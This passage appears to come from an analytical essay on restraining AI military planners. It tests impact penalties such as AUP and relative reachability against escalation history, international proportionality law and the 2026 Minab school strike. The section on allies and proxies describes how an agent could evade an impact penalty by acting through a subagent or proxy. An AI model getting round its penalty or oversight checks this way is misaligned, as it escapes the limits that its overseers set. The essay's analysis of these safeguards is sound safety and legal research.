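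AUP has a different fault. Turner and colleagues made it penalize gains in attainable value so that an agent would not resist its off-switch, but the formula treats an incoming missile the same way. If doing nothing means destruction, a successful defence raises the planner's attainable values far above the baseline, and AUP penalizes the whole difference. Scaling increases the penalty further, because it divides by what the force could attain after doing nothing, which is close to zero for a force about to be destroyed. A designer could lower the penalty weight until the planner chose to defend the force, but a weight that low might restrain nothing when there is no attack.

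For the car, Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default than inaction, such as following the road, though they say such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. The military counterpart would be standing defensive orders: hold present positions, fire back at attackers, keep the radars on and evacuate the wounded. In the formula, ∅ would then mean carrying out those orders for one step. The planner would be penalised only for going beyond ordinary defence, for instance by bombing an airfield that had taken no part in the attack.

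Governments have written orders of this kind for people. The American strategist Thomas Schelling describes two in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government gave the order. They were to treat any order to stop as false, and to go on resisting even if the enemy threatened to bomb in reprisal. A Swiss order of April 1940 told every soldier that Switzerland would fight and that any indication to the contrary was enemy propaganda. Orders this plain would be fairly easy to simulate, which a baseline requires. But they would have a serious drawback as a baseline for a machine, because obeying a genuine ceasefire would count as a departure and be penalised, while fighting on would not.

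Someone also has to write the orders that serve as the baseline. Lindner and colleagues consider a baseline policy that experts know to be safe, but warn that designing one takes time and is not always feasible. They say that finding safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control is an open problem, which researchers must solve before anyone can use impact penalties there.

A general staff has the expertise to set the baseline, but the crisis of July 1914 shows why it should not do so alone. Germany's mobilisation plan sent troops over the Belgian border to seize the transport hub of Liège, which would activate Britain's treaty commitment to defend Belgium. Keeping Britain out of the war was a central goal of German diplomacy. According to Morgan and colleagues at RAND, only the army could have explained to the German chancellor that mobilising against France meant marching into Belgium.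 With that plan as the baseline, an AI planner would have incurred no impact penalty for invading Belgium, but would have incurred one for stopping at the border.

Political leaders would therefore need to read and approve the baseline themselves, and do so again whenever commanders asked to change it. Commanders would ask often, since the impact penalty would no longer apply to anything they could get written into the orders.

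### Who pays for retaliation

The stepwise baseline compares acting with not acting from the planner's current situation. Suppose the planner strikes an airfield today and the enemy bombs a port in reply tomorrow. After the bombing, the port is in ruins whether or not the planner acts again, so its loss cancels out of later comparisons. Retaliation can add to the penalty only on the day of the strike, through the planner's forecast.

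The formula shows how much depends on that forecast. Take one auxiliary goal. Let g be the amount by which the strike would raise the planner's attainable value if the enemy let it pass, L the amount the planner would lose through retaliation, and p the probability of retaliation in the planner's model. Leaving out discounting, and assuming the enemy would not otherwise attack,

Q(s, strike) − Q(s, ∅) = g − pL,

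and the penalty for this goal is |g − pL|. If the strike opens no new options, g is 0 and the penalty is pL. A planner whose model sets p at zero pays nothing, however likely retaliation really is. It also pays nothing if its model assumes that the enemy was going to attack anyway, because the loss then appears on both sides of the comparison.

When the strike does open new options, the formula can reward provocation, because the expected loss offsets the gain before the absolute value is taken. If g is 4, L is 8 and p is one half, the penalty is zero, whereas it would be 4 if the model predicted no reply. With these values of g and L, the penalty falls as the probability of retaliation rises from zero to one half. A designer could keep the gain and loss from cancelling by taking the absolute difference separately for each possible enemy reply and then averaging.

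Turner and colleagues meant the stepwise baseline to allow for the responses of other agents, such as nearby humans. This makes sense in a factory, where a robot should accept the new layout and carry on if workers rearrange the shelves after it moves a crate. But in war, the enemy's response may be the worst consequence of an act.

The bombing of cities in 1940 shows how much of an escalation a stepwise penalty could miss. On 24 August a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, its bombing campaign against British cities. A planner advising the British would have been penalized for the Blitz only to the extent that it predicted the campaign before the Berlin raid. Mazarr and colleagues add that a conflict can escalate through a series of events that each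 look minor, such as the advance to the Yalu river in Korea. A stepwise penalty would have counted each day's advance, but it would never have counted the war with China if the planner's model had not predicted China's entry.

The older inaction baseline would count the whole escalation spiral, because it compares the actual war with one in which the planner never acted. But somebody would have to simulate months of that other war, including the enemy's decisions, and could not check the result against observation. The planner would also have an incentive to offset its own successes, for example by abandoning a town after collecting the reward for capturing it.

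Rollouts have a related problem, because they would show the planner doing nothing while the enemy retaliated. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the simulated agent could follow its current policy instead. Against an enemy, though, the best policy depends on what the enemy will do, which depends in turn on what the enemy expects the planner to do, so the penalty would be only as reliable as the planner's wargaming.

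### A discount for the strong

Let S be AUP's scale, the total the planner could attain after doing nothing. An action that raises the total by G, without lowering the value for any auxiliary goal, costs

λ × G/S.

A side whose S is ten times as large therefore receives a tenth of the penalty for the same gain. The enemy faces the same additional missiles in either case, and may fear them more if they give that side a force that could disarm it.

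The division also makes the penalty smaller for gradual expansion than for sudden expansion. If a planner doubles its total options in one move, the penalty is λ. If it doubles them in two equal moves, the penalty is λ × (1/2 + 1/3), or about 0.83λ, because the second move starts from a larger total. With many small moves, the penalty approaches λ × ln 2, or about 0.69λ, which is almost a third less than for a single move. Expanding slowly could give the enemy time to object, but it could also produce a build-up in which no single step looks important.

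Turner and colleagues offer designers the alternative of dividing by the penalty for some mild action. If that action were a routine patrol, and a patrol changed a strong side's prospects no more than a weak side's, both sides would receive the same penalty for the same gain. Dropping the scale, as the SafeLife version did, also removes the strong side's discount, but it makes the appropriate λ depend on the arbitrary size of the auxiliary rewards.

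### Whose options to count

Both penalties measure what the agent itself can still do. For a household robot, this is a reasonable stand-in for what other people can do, since a broken vase is lost to everyone. It is less reliable in war, where one side's loss is often the other's gain. A designer could instead estimate what another party could attain and penalise the planner for reducing it.

Counting the enemy's losses would discourage nearly all fighting, because most attacks, such as jamming a radar or cutting a supply road, are meant to take away something the enemy can do. Penalizing a shorter list of effects would be more practical. The risk factors that Mazarr and colleagues identify include threats to an enemy's political leadership and anything that looks like preparation for a disarming strike on its nuclear forces. A penalty only for reducing the enemy's control over its nuclear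 weapons, or its ability to retreat or negotiate, could rule out the attacks on missile submarines and early-warning radars that worried Posen, while leaving tanks and artillery as ordinary targets.

Penalizing civilian losses would protect power stations, bridges and farmland, but it would do little to prevent acts that alarm a government without directly harming civilians. Sinking a missile submarine in the Arctic or moving bombers forward would not count as a civilian loss unless the planner's model predicted a nuclear reply.

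A penalty could also cover what the planner's own political leaders lose, chiefly the power to stop fighting. It would apply to any act that made it harder for them to accept a ceasefire, withdraw or return to limited aims. It would still allow a savage campaign, provided the leaders could end it whenever they liked.

But leaders sometimes want to give up a choice. In 1958 the United States landed ten or twelve thousand troops in Lebanon during a crisis. In Schelling's account, the landing worked partly because the Americans could no longer retreat gracefully under pressure, which left the next dangerous move to the Soviet Union. A planner penalized for narrowing its leaders' choices would have advised against the landing.

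Even so, a penalty on lost political choices, combined with the short list of enemy abilities, seems the best fit. It would penalize the acts that turn a limited war into an unlimited one and leave most ordinary fighting unpenalized. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a way to build something similar, by giving each state of the world its own weight in the relative reachability sum and learning the weights from human feedback. States in which the war ends by agreement could then count far more than others.

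Those weights would be hard to get right, because an impact penalty has to produce a single number. Mazarr and colleagues built a tool for assessing escalation risk and concluded that the risk is subjective, depends on perception and cannot be reduced to a single number. Their tool sorts actions only into broad categories.

### Acting through allies and proxies

An impact penalty can miss what an agent does through others, whatever the penalty measures. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures* examines how an agent might get round a penalty by using a subagent, another agent that it creates or directs. In outline, the subagent gains the power, while the original agent's measured abilities stay as they would have been if it had done nothing.

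A wartime planner would already have allies and proxies, so it would not need to build a subagent. Suppose it passes target coordinates to a friendly militia, which then shells a town across the border. The planner has neither gained nor lost any ability, so AUP and relative reachability penalize it only slightly unless its model predicts consequences for its own side. Yet Mazarr and colleagues' risk factors include allies and proxies who worsen tensions or create the basis for a wider war.

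Allies can also narrow a planner's options. In the 1950s Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader on Taiwan, moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island just off the Chinese mainland that would have been hard to evacuate under attack. Schelling argues that this deepened a commitment the United States might have preferred not to have. An American planner would have incurred no impact penalty, because it had done nothing.

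One possible fix is for the penalty to measure how well the agent could achieve its own main goal. A subagent that works towards that goal raises this measure, so the penalty increases. But anything else that brings victory closer also raises the measure, so a military planner would be penalised for doing its job.

### Deterrence and the price of known restraint

Some strategists would object to any attempt to limit escalation by AI planners, because the ability to escalate can prevent wars. Hudson Institute's *Herman Kahn* presents *On Escalation*, Kahn's book about the escalation ladder, as a theory of bargaining through threats and responses. A side has less to bargain with if its opponent can see that it will not escalate.

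The Berlin Wall is Schelling's example of how an enemy can use a known restraint. When the Wall went up, Western governments could interpret their commitment to the city as not requiring them to oppose the Wall by force. Schelling thinks the Soviets probably expected them to choose this less dangerous reading, and that an unavoidable obligation to knock the Wall down might have prevented its construction. RAND (2016) found that competitors were using measures short of war to exploit and stretch American thresholds in Europe, Asia and the Middle East. Morgan and colleagues agree that steps meant to prevent inadvertent escalation may encourage the other side to escalate deliberately, because they signal a reluctance to fight at higher levels of violence.

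An impact penalty could be especially easy to exploit because it is so exact. An enemy who knew the auxiliary goals and λ could work out which provocations the planner would leave unanswered because the penalty for responding would exceed the reward. The enemy could also raise that penalty by making convincing threats, since the penalty for a strike that opens no new options is pL and such threats increase p.

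It is harder to establish how often restraint invites attack. In one much-discussed case, Secretary of State Dean Acheson gave a speech that left South Korea outside the American defence perimeter, before the North invaded in 1950. Schelling knew of no decisive evidence that the speech had influenced the Soviets, the Chinese or the Koreans.

The main reply to the objection is that visible options frighten as well as deter. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, a problem the political scientist Robert Jervis called the security dilemma. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997) explains that this dilemma underlies the "spiral model", in which states that want only security still end up competing. The dilemma's severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether the two look different. A short-range anti-aircraft battery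 protects a city without threatening anyone else's, while a bomber base can both protect a city and threaten others.

This distinction suggests that a restraint need not weaken deterrence much if it does not limit defence. Morgan and colleagues consider deterrence more reliable when a state backs its threats of punishment with a visible ability to defeat the enemy's escalation. They also found that attempts to impose escalation dominance more often led opponents to escalate in return.

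Threats also cannot prevent inadvertent escalation, because a government that does not see a threshold does not know it has a choice to make. It needs a warning, and warnings often fail. Posen, an American scholar, could point out that a conventional war might leave Soviet nuclear forces vulnerable, but Soviet leaders could hardly have advertised that weakness themselves. In 1950 China tried to signal that it would fight rather than let American forces occupy all of North Korea, but Washington failed to understand. Historians long thought that the American approach to the Yalu triggered China's intervention, but later work in Chinese records suggests that the threshold was the 38th parallel, much farther south.

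Escalation can be inadvertent even when leaders authorise every attack. In Posen's scenario, NATO leaders approve the attacks on the radars and Soviet leaders approve the reply, but NATO does not realise how its attacks look from Moscow. An AI planner could easily make the same mistake. The risk should not be exaggerated, though. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, cautions that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have begun without policymakers' authorisation, and Kahn thought nuclear annihilation was unlikely to come about by accident.

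Deterrence also needs some restraint that the enemy can see. Morgan and colleagues argue that, in a limited war with a regional nuclear power, the enemy must be reasonably confident that American forces will respect critical thresholds if it does the same. Otherwise it gains nothing by holding back. A planner that reliably stayed below those thresholds would make it easier for the enemy to believe that American forces will respect them.

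Under a stepwise baseline, AUP also does not penalize the planner for keeping the missiles and aircraft its side already has, because they are present whether or not the planner acts. It does penalize acquiring more or moving them closer. Leaders could also reserve the right to overrule the planner, although an enemy would give this less weight if the fighting moved too fast for leaders to use it.

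Publishing the defensive baseline while keeping the penalty weight secret could reduce the remaining risk, though neither Schelling nor the alignment researchers propose this. Schelling thought that the Swiss and Norwegian orders might have helped to deter an attack by making resistance more credible. A published baseline could do the same, since an attacker would know that the planner could answer a direct attack without a penalty, but not how much provocation would make it go further. It would protect less against moves like the Berlin Wall, which the Soviet side could build without attacking anyone's troops.

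## What the two legal proportionality rules forbid

States already accept two public legal limits on force called proportionality, which come from separate bodies of law. Attack proportionality belongs to international humanitarian law, which binds both sides in a war regardless of who started it, and applies to each attack separately. Self-defence proportionality belongs to the law on when a state may use force at all, and limits the response as a whole. If a navy sank an enemy cruiser far out at sea in response to a scuffle between border guards, it might harm no civilians and so comply with attack proportionality, but it would almost certainly break self-defence proportionality.

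### How attack proportionality works

The standard text on wartime proportionality is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 turns this into duties for "those who plan or decide upon an attack". If an AI planner proposes bombing a fuel depot on the edge of a town, where an enemy armoured brigade will refuel tonight, the officers who receive the proposal have several questions to settle.

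The first question under the two rules is whether an act is an attack. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", so the term covers shelling by a besieged garrison as well as by an invader. The definition includes bombing a depot but not photographing it.

The depot must also be a military objective. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from an American national security journal, sets out the test in Article 52. The object must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so a depot that the army abandoned last year would fail the test. If officers doubt whether a place such as a school has a military use, they must presume it is civilian. Proportionality matters only for targets that pass this test,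 because the law forbids attacks on civilian objects however few people the attacks would hurt.

Next, officers consider the expected civilian harm, which Article 57 requires them to reduce before they weigh it. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum, and warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit. In the example, they might attack after the nearby market closes and use a smaller bomb. Only the harm they still expect after these steps goes into the comparison.

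The other side of the comparison is the military advantage. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and monitors compliance with the Geneva Conventions, published a commentary on the Protocol in 1987. Under the commentary's interpretation, a "concrete and direct" advantage must be substantial and relatively close, so gains that are barely perceptible or would appear only in the long term are disregarded. Delaying the brigade counts as an advantage, but a hope that the raid will make the enemy government more willing to negotiate does not.

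An advantage that consists only of having more choices later, with no particular use in view, is hard to describe as "concrete and direct". Read strictly, then, the rule does not let a planner justify civilian deaths by a gain in options alone. Britain, Germany and several other states loosened the test somewhat when they ratified the Protocol, by declaring that they would judge the advantage of an attack as a whole and not of its isolated parts. They had a reasonable case, since an attack in one place can help an operation in another. In 1944 the Allies bombed the Pas de Calais partly to make Germany expect a landing there, which helped the actual landing in Normandy. But the more broadly officers may define an operation, the more easily they can find an advantage in almost any strike.

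The last step is to decide whether the harm would be excessive. No treaty attaches a number to the word, though armed forces and researchers have tried to. Even one death can be excessive if the advantage is trivial. Many military lawyers accept that a great enough advantage could justify very extensive civilian losses, but the ICRC's commentary rejects this.

The best-known statement of how to judge proportionality comes from the trial of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. In 2003 the judges of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal asked what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected, making reasonable use of the information available. Judges therefore can't convict an officer on the basis of hindsight, though a sincere belief is no defence if the officer formed it carelessly. One incident in the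 case was the shelling of a football match in the suburb of Dobrinja. A significant number of soldiers were present, but the crowd of about 200 also included many children. Without using a formula, the judges found that anyone attacking such a crowd would clearly expect excessive civilian harm.

Article 57 also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack already decided on once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. That duty would be hard to fulfil if a planner released a salvo and moved on to its next task, unless a person or a system kept watching the target.

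### Choosing the less dangerous target

Article 57(3) adds a duty to compare targets. When an attacker can choose between several military objectives "for obtaining a similar military advantage", it must attack the one where it expects the least danger to civilians. Suppose a planner wants to stop ammunition trains. It could bomb a station in the middle of a town or a bridge ten kilometres outside it, and either attack would halt the trains for a week. It must choose the bridge, even if bombing the station would be proportionate.

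This duty suits a machine better than the main rule does, because the planner only has to rank the targets by danger to civilians, not weigh lives against military advantage. But the duty applies only when the targets offer similar advantages. If bombing the station would halt the trains for a month, the advantages differ and the duty no longer determines which target to choose. A planner that forecasts in fine detail could nearly always find some difference in advantage between two targets, so its designers would have to set a margin within which advantages count as similar.

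Article 57(3) can make escalation more likely. Suppose two radars cover the same stretch of coast, one in a busy port and the other on an empty headland, and the headland radar also provides warning of nuclear missiles. If destroying either one would open the same gap for aircraft, Article 57(3) directs the planner to the headland, where fewer civilians are at risk. States tend to put early-warning stations, missile silos and submarine patrols far from towns, so a planner that considered only danger to civilians would tend to choose the targets most likely to alarm a nuclear power.

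### Whom the rule binds, and when breaking it is a crime

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, including Britain, France, Russia, China and Ukraine. The United States, Israel, Iran, India and Pakistan have not. They are still bound by customary law, which grows out of what states do and accept as obligatory. The ICRC's 2005 study of custom lists attack proportionality as a rule for all armed conflicts, and the United States accepts the basic principle. The study also includes the duty in Article 57(3) to choose the less dangerous target, but the US Army wrote in 1991 that this provision was not part of customary law. A planner built for an alliance might therefore need different settings for different members.

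The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes some disproportionate attacks a war crime, but its wording is narrower than the Protocol's. The Protocol covers attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, while the Statute covers someone who intentionally launches an attack knowing that it will cause harm that is "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" military advantage. The extra words protect commanders who faced a close decision or made an honest mistake. They also mean that a planner designed only to keep its users from being prosecuted under the Statute would approve attacks that the Protocol forbids.

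### Soldiers, manoeuvres and threats

The comparison leaves out enemy combatants. If an attack kills every soldier in a division camped in the desert, with no civilians nearby, none of those deaths count against the attacker. Other rules protect soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, but attack proportionality does not require the advantage to be worth the lives of those still fighting. Their government may well weigh those deaths, however, and may escalate in response.

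Many moves that frighten governments, such as bringing bombers forward, mobilising reserves or putting nuclear forces on alert, are not attacks, because they involve no violence against the adversary. The Protocol does require constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, including troop movements. That duty might keep tanks off a road full of refugees, but it would not stop them from massing at the border.

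Attack proportionality still discourages some escalation. An air force that moves from bombing military bases to bombing power stations, bridges and city districts escalates by attacking new kinds of target, and it also sharply increases the civilian harm it must justify. The rule applies to every strike in such a campaign. It does little to limit escalation in a naval war or a contest between missile forces, which could be far more dangerous and involve few civilians until the end.

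### Indirect and cumulative harm

How much the rule covers depends on how far ahead an attacker has to look. *Deciding under algorithms*, by the independent legal researcher Geairon, gives the example of an electrical substation that supplies both military equipment and a city. The explosion might hurt nobody, but the blackout could stop hospital equipment and water pumps. Geairon argues that humanitarian law requires attackers to weigh such indirect, delayed and structural effects. In recent wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan, the prolonged failure of connected services harmed civilians more than the first strike did.

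The ICRC has long taken a similar position, that attackers must count the indirect effects they can foresee. The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual is more restrictive. It includes the deaths of hospital patients soon after a strike on a power plant, but excludes "remote" harms, such as jobs lost when a tank factory burns down. One reason given is that remote harms are hard to predict and other people's actions may prevent or worsen them. The two positions agree on the patients and most economic losses. They could differ on a cholera outbreak several weeks after the pumps fail, which an epidemiologist might foresee but a targeting officer might call remote.

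AI forecasting changes this dispute because the law judges an attacker on what it could reasonably anticipate. Officers who knew only in general terms that a blackout would do harm had wide latitude. A model of the grid can estimate how long an outage will last and which hospitals will lose power, and Geairon argues that such tools raise the legal standard of diligence. An army with a good model therefore has more harm to justify than one without. Better forecasts also raise impact penalties, but under the law the added harm can still be acceptable if the military advantage is great enough.

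Geairon also warns that wartime records often omit improvised repairs and informal aid routes. A model will overestimate the harm from a strike if its data leave out the repairs, and underestimate the harm from cutting an aid route that the data leave out. Casualty estimates can also miss much of the harm from losing a school. Schools can serve as shelters and community centres, so losing one can disrupt a district for years.

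Cumulative harm is harder still, because the rule applies to each attack separately. Suppose five substations supply a city, and any one of them can keep the hospitals running. Destroying the first four causes little civilian harm, but destroying the last causes a disaster. A planner that assesses each strike separately will approve the first four and may reject the fifth, but by then the hospitals depend on a single substation, and one accident there would cut their power. If it assesses all five strikes as a single attack, it has to count the disaster from the start. States that insist on judging the advantage of an attack as a whole have no good reason to judge its harm strike by strike.

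The wartime proportionality rule sets no limit on the number of attacks, so total civilian harm can be very large even if every attack complies. In a July 2026 letter to Israel about the war in Iran, published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2026), five UN experts passed on reports that the fighting had affected 1,507 schools and killed at least 3,375 civilians by 6 April. These are allegations the experts received, not findings, and they do not show that any particular attack was disproportionate.

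A wider war would be an attack's most indirect effect. Under today's rule of attack proportionality, British planners of the 1940 raid on Berlin would have had to consider civilians there, but not normally the Londoners who later died in the Blitz. Even broad accounts of indirect harm, such as Geairon's, deal mainly with physical dependence, such as pumps that stop because a substation has burned. Retaliation depends on a decision by the enemy, who is responsible for it. A lawyer could argue that the estimate of civilian harm should include a foreseeable reprisal on civilians, but the rule's text does not mention escalation, and a planner that followed the ordinary interpretation would leave the risk out.

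### The Minab school strike

Every step of the attack rule relies on information about the target. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern city of Minab. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) gives the Iranian state media's toll of 168 dead, most of them children. The school had once been part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound, but a fence built between 2013 and 2016 separated the two. The New York Times (2026) found satellite images showing that the watchtowers were gone and that the school had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. People familiar with the preliminary findings of the US military's inquiry told the newspaper that the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled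 the building a military target.

According to Just Security, if officers really took the school for an unoccupied military building, they would have expected little or no civilian harm, and the attack would have looked proportionate. When expected harm is close to zero, almost any military advantage is enough to make an attack proportionate. Given the same data, an AI planner that understood "excessive" perfectly would also have approved the strike.

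The children's legal protection therefore depended on the duty to verify the target. The school was a fixed site that had been civilian for about a decade, as commercial satellite images showed. Just Security finds the strike hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reached the same conclusion within two weeks of the strike. Just Security also reports that three missiles hit the compound, and that after the first hit the principal began calling parents to collect their children. Officers who learned of survivors while they could still hold back or divert the remaining missiles would have had a duty to do so.

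The Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026). An official told KEYT, a Californian television station, that investigators had submitted them to US Central Command in April, and that the delay came from a need to examine failures going back years. Bloomberg gave a different explanation, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). It reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were holding the report until after the elections of 3 November.

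A UN fact-finding mission published its conclusions on 17 September. According to Associated Press, it found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both in Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd. US Central Command denies responsibility for the Lamerd strike. The mission's report is not binding. The mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. That rules out a stray missile, but officers could still have aimed at the building because they mistook it for part of the base. An earlier Just Security article discussed a different offence, intentionally attacking a civilian object. It argued that a prosecution for that offence would probably fail if nobody in the chain had known the building was a school, and that dereliction of duty under US military law was a more realistic charge.

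Press accounts, which rely mainly on unnamed officials, differ over software's role. In March, the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but no one saw the note because two systems did not exchange data. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three of CNN's sources said that the targeting platform displayed warnings to recheck old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency".

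In September, Bloomberg's sources in the Pentagon review listed over-reliance on AI, along with old imagery and staff cuts, as factors in the strike on an Iranian school. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) retells that account under a headline that overstates the evidence. A French version, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, identifies the system as Maven, made by the American company Palantir. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). Maven also contained Anthropic's language model Claude, which, according to The Decoder, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role,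 if any, Claude had in this strike (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, The Next Web, June 2026).

Most of these accounts agree that the target list contained old data and that nobody with the power to stop the strike rechecked it. If CNN's sources are right, a better warning would not have been enough. A planner would have to hold back each target until someone had confirmed its current use, which would slow a campaign that depends on hitting a thousand targets in a day.

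### Measuring self-defence by the injury or by the purpose

Self-defence proportionality covers some of what the attack rule leaves out. The UN Charter bans states from using force against each other, but Article 51 makes an exception for self-defence against an armed attack. The Charter does not mention proportionality, but customary law requires it. The usual historical source is a letter that Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, wrote in 1841 after British forces destroyed the steamboat *Caroline* in American waters. Webster wrote that an act of self-defence "must be limited by that necessity, and kept clearly within it".

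Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, separates necessity from proportionality. Force is necessary only if the victim could not reasonably stop the attack by other means, such as negotiation or sanctions. Proportionality then limits how long the victim may fight, over what area, against which targets, with what weapons and with what total effect. This assessment covers harm to civilians, other countries and the environment. Dead soldiers and destroyed military equipment also count, although they are not counted in attack proportionality.

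Lawyers disagree about whether the response must be proportionate to the injury the victim suffered (the injury measure) or to what the victim needs to do to end the attack (the purpose measure). Suppose enemy guns kill five soldiers at a border post and are about to fire again, and the only way to stop them is a raid that would kill fifty people. The injury measure would probably forbid the raid, and the purpose measure would allow it. Now suppose a missile has killed five hundred people, but its launcher is already destroyed and no further attack is expected. The injury measure seems to allow heavy retaliation, while the purpose measure would allow little or no force because there is little or nothing left for it to achieve.

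The International Court of Justice has used language that supports both.

- In *Nicaragua* (1986), the United States defended its actions as help for El Salvador, where Nicaragua was supplying rebels. The Court held that mining Nicaragua's ports and attacking its oil installations could not be proportionate to that aid, which resembles the injury measure. It also objected that the American actions had continued long after any armed attack by Nicaragua could reasonably be supposed, which fits the purpose measure.
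- In its *Nuclear Weapons* opinion (1996), the Court declined to rule out even nuclear weapons when a state's survival is at stake. A limit based on purpose can lead there.
- *Oil Platforms* (2003) concerned American attacks on Iran in 1988, after a mine had badly damaged a US warship without killing anyone. The Court compared that damage with the whole American operation, which destroyed two Iranian frigates and other vessels and aircraft, and found the response disproportionate.
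- In *Armed Activities* (2005), Uganda had answered cross-border raids by seizing towns and airports in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, many hundreds of kilometres from its border. The Court found this neither proportionate to the raids nor necessary for self-defence.

Roscini says most scholars favour the purpose measure, and he agrees, because a strict comparison of injuries could deprive a state of its only effective defence. The size of the original attack then serves as evidence of the state's purpose, since a far larger response suggests that the state wanted to punish its enemy or gain something else. Roberto Ago, who studied the question for the UN's International Law Commission, wrote that a state facing a series of small attacks may answer with one much larger action to end them.

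The injury measure would limit escalation better than the purpose measure. If each side responded with no more harm than it had just suffered, and both counted harm in the same way, the exchanges could not grow. Under the purpose measure they could, because each side can sincerely believe that slightly more force will make the other stop. In a real war the two sides would not count harm in the same way, which reduces the injury measure's advantage.

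Even when self-defence proportionality is measured against the purpose of the defence, it restrains much that attack proportionality permits. It discourages a state from answering a local attack in distant places, a form of horizontal escalation. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, Britain generally refrained from attacking military targets on the Argentine mainland. The rule also discourages a state from using its most destructive weapons where lesser ones would do. An attack has to satisfy both rules. Bombing a civilian factory that finances the aggressor might serve self-defence, but humanitarian law would still forbid it.

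The limit is loosest where escalation is most dangerous. A state that faces conquest may use far more force than one that has lost a patrol boat, and the Court's nuclear opinion leaves open whether it may use nuclear weapons. The rule sets no permitted level of force for an aggressor, because all of an aggressor's force is unlawful. If an AI planner worked for a government that had started a war, this body of law would require that government to stop fighting.

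Anyone programming the rule would have to choose between the injury measure and the purpose measure, and lawyers have not settled that choice. Roscini says the injury measure would be easier to encode because it compares quantities, whereas the preferred purpose measure weighs unlike things. Citing a 2019 ICRC paper, Roscini also doubts that AI can handle abstract ideas such as reasonableness. That objection is now out of date, because language models can discuss both measures competently, but a government would still have to tell the planner which one to apply. The government would also need to be able to interrupt the planner, because a state's right to self-defence lapses once the UN Security Council takes effective measures to restore peace.

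### Whether the limit lasts through the war

In a long campaign, it matters a great deal whether a state must satisfy self-defence proportionality only when it decides to fight or throughout the fighting. Christopher Greenwood, a British lawyer who later became a judge of the International Court of Justice, argued in 1989 that the rule applies throughout. On this view, a state may fight only until it has neutralised the attack, and in principle only in the areas the attack affects, though a full-scale invasion justifies a much wider defence. Greenwood accepted that the rule has less influence on the choice of weapons as the violence grows. Roscini also holds that the limit applies throughout, because what a state needs for its defence changes as the fighting does.

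The Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein disagreed. He held that an attack has to be grave enough to justify a war in response, but once it is, the defender may fight on until the enemy is totally defeated. Few people think, for example, that the Allies should have stopped at Germany's border in 1944 and left its government in place to rearm. A defender that has to halt whenever the immediate danger recedes also gives the aggressor time to recover and choose when to attack next.

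Greenwood's position seems stronger because it can accommodate that example. If an enemy will keep attacking for as long as it has an army, then defence requires destroying the army. Dinstein's position has more trouble with a limited attack that turns into a large war, since it removes the limit once the war grows. Of the scholars who take positions in between, some doubt that overthrowing a government could ever be proportionate, while others would allow it in the rare case where nothing else would end the threat.

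On Dinstein's view, political leaders would decide the question at the outset, and an AI planner could then treat victory as its goal. On Greenwood's view, the planner would need a goal with an end point, such as expelling the invader, and someone would have to review that goal as the war changed. In Korea, where the UN forces also had a General Assembly mandate, a planner told to repel the attack would have stopped at the 38th parallel in early October 1950, while one told to defeat North Korea would have continued towards the Chinese border.

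### Why outside enforcement is weak

At least at first, states judge for themselves how much force their defence requires, and much of the evidence is secret. The Security Council can intervene, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution against itself or an ally. The International Court of Justice can hear a case between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, and it usually rules long after the fighting.

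Its record in the cases above is poor. The *Oil Platforms* judgment came fifteen years after the attacks and awarded Iran nothing, because the Court found that the United States had not broken the particular treaty under which Iran had sued. After the *Nicaragua* judgment, the United States refused to pay reparations and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. The Court ordered Uganda to pay the Congo 325 million dollars, and Uganda began paying, but the order came in 2022, about 24 years after the invasion.

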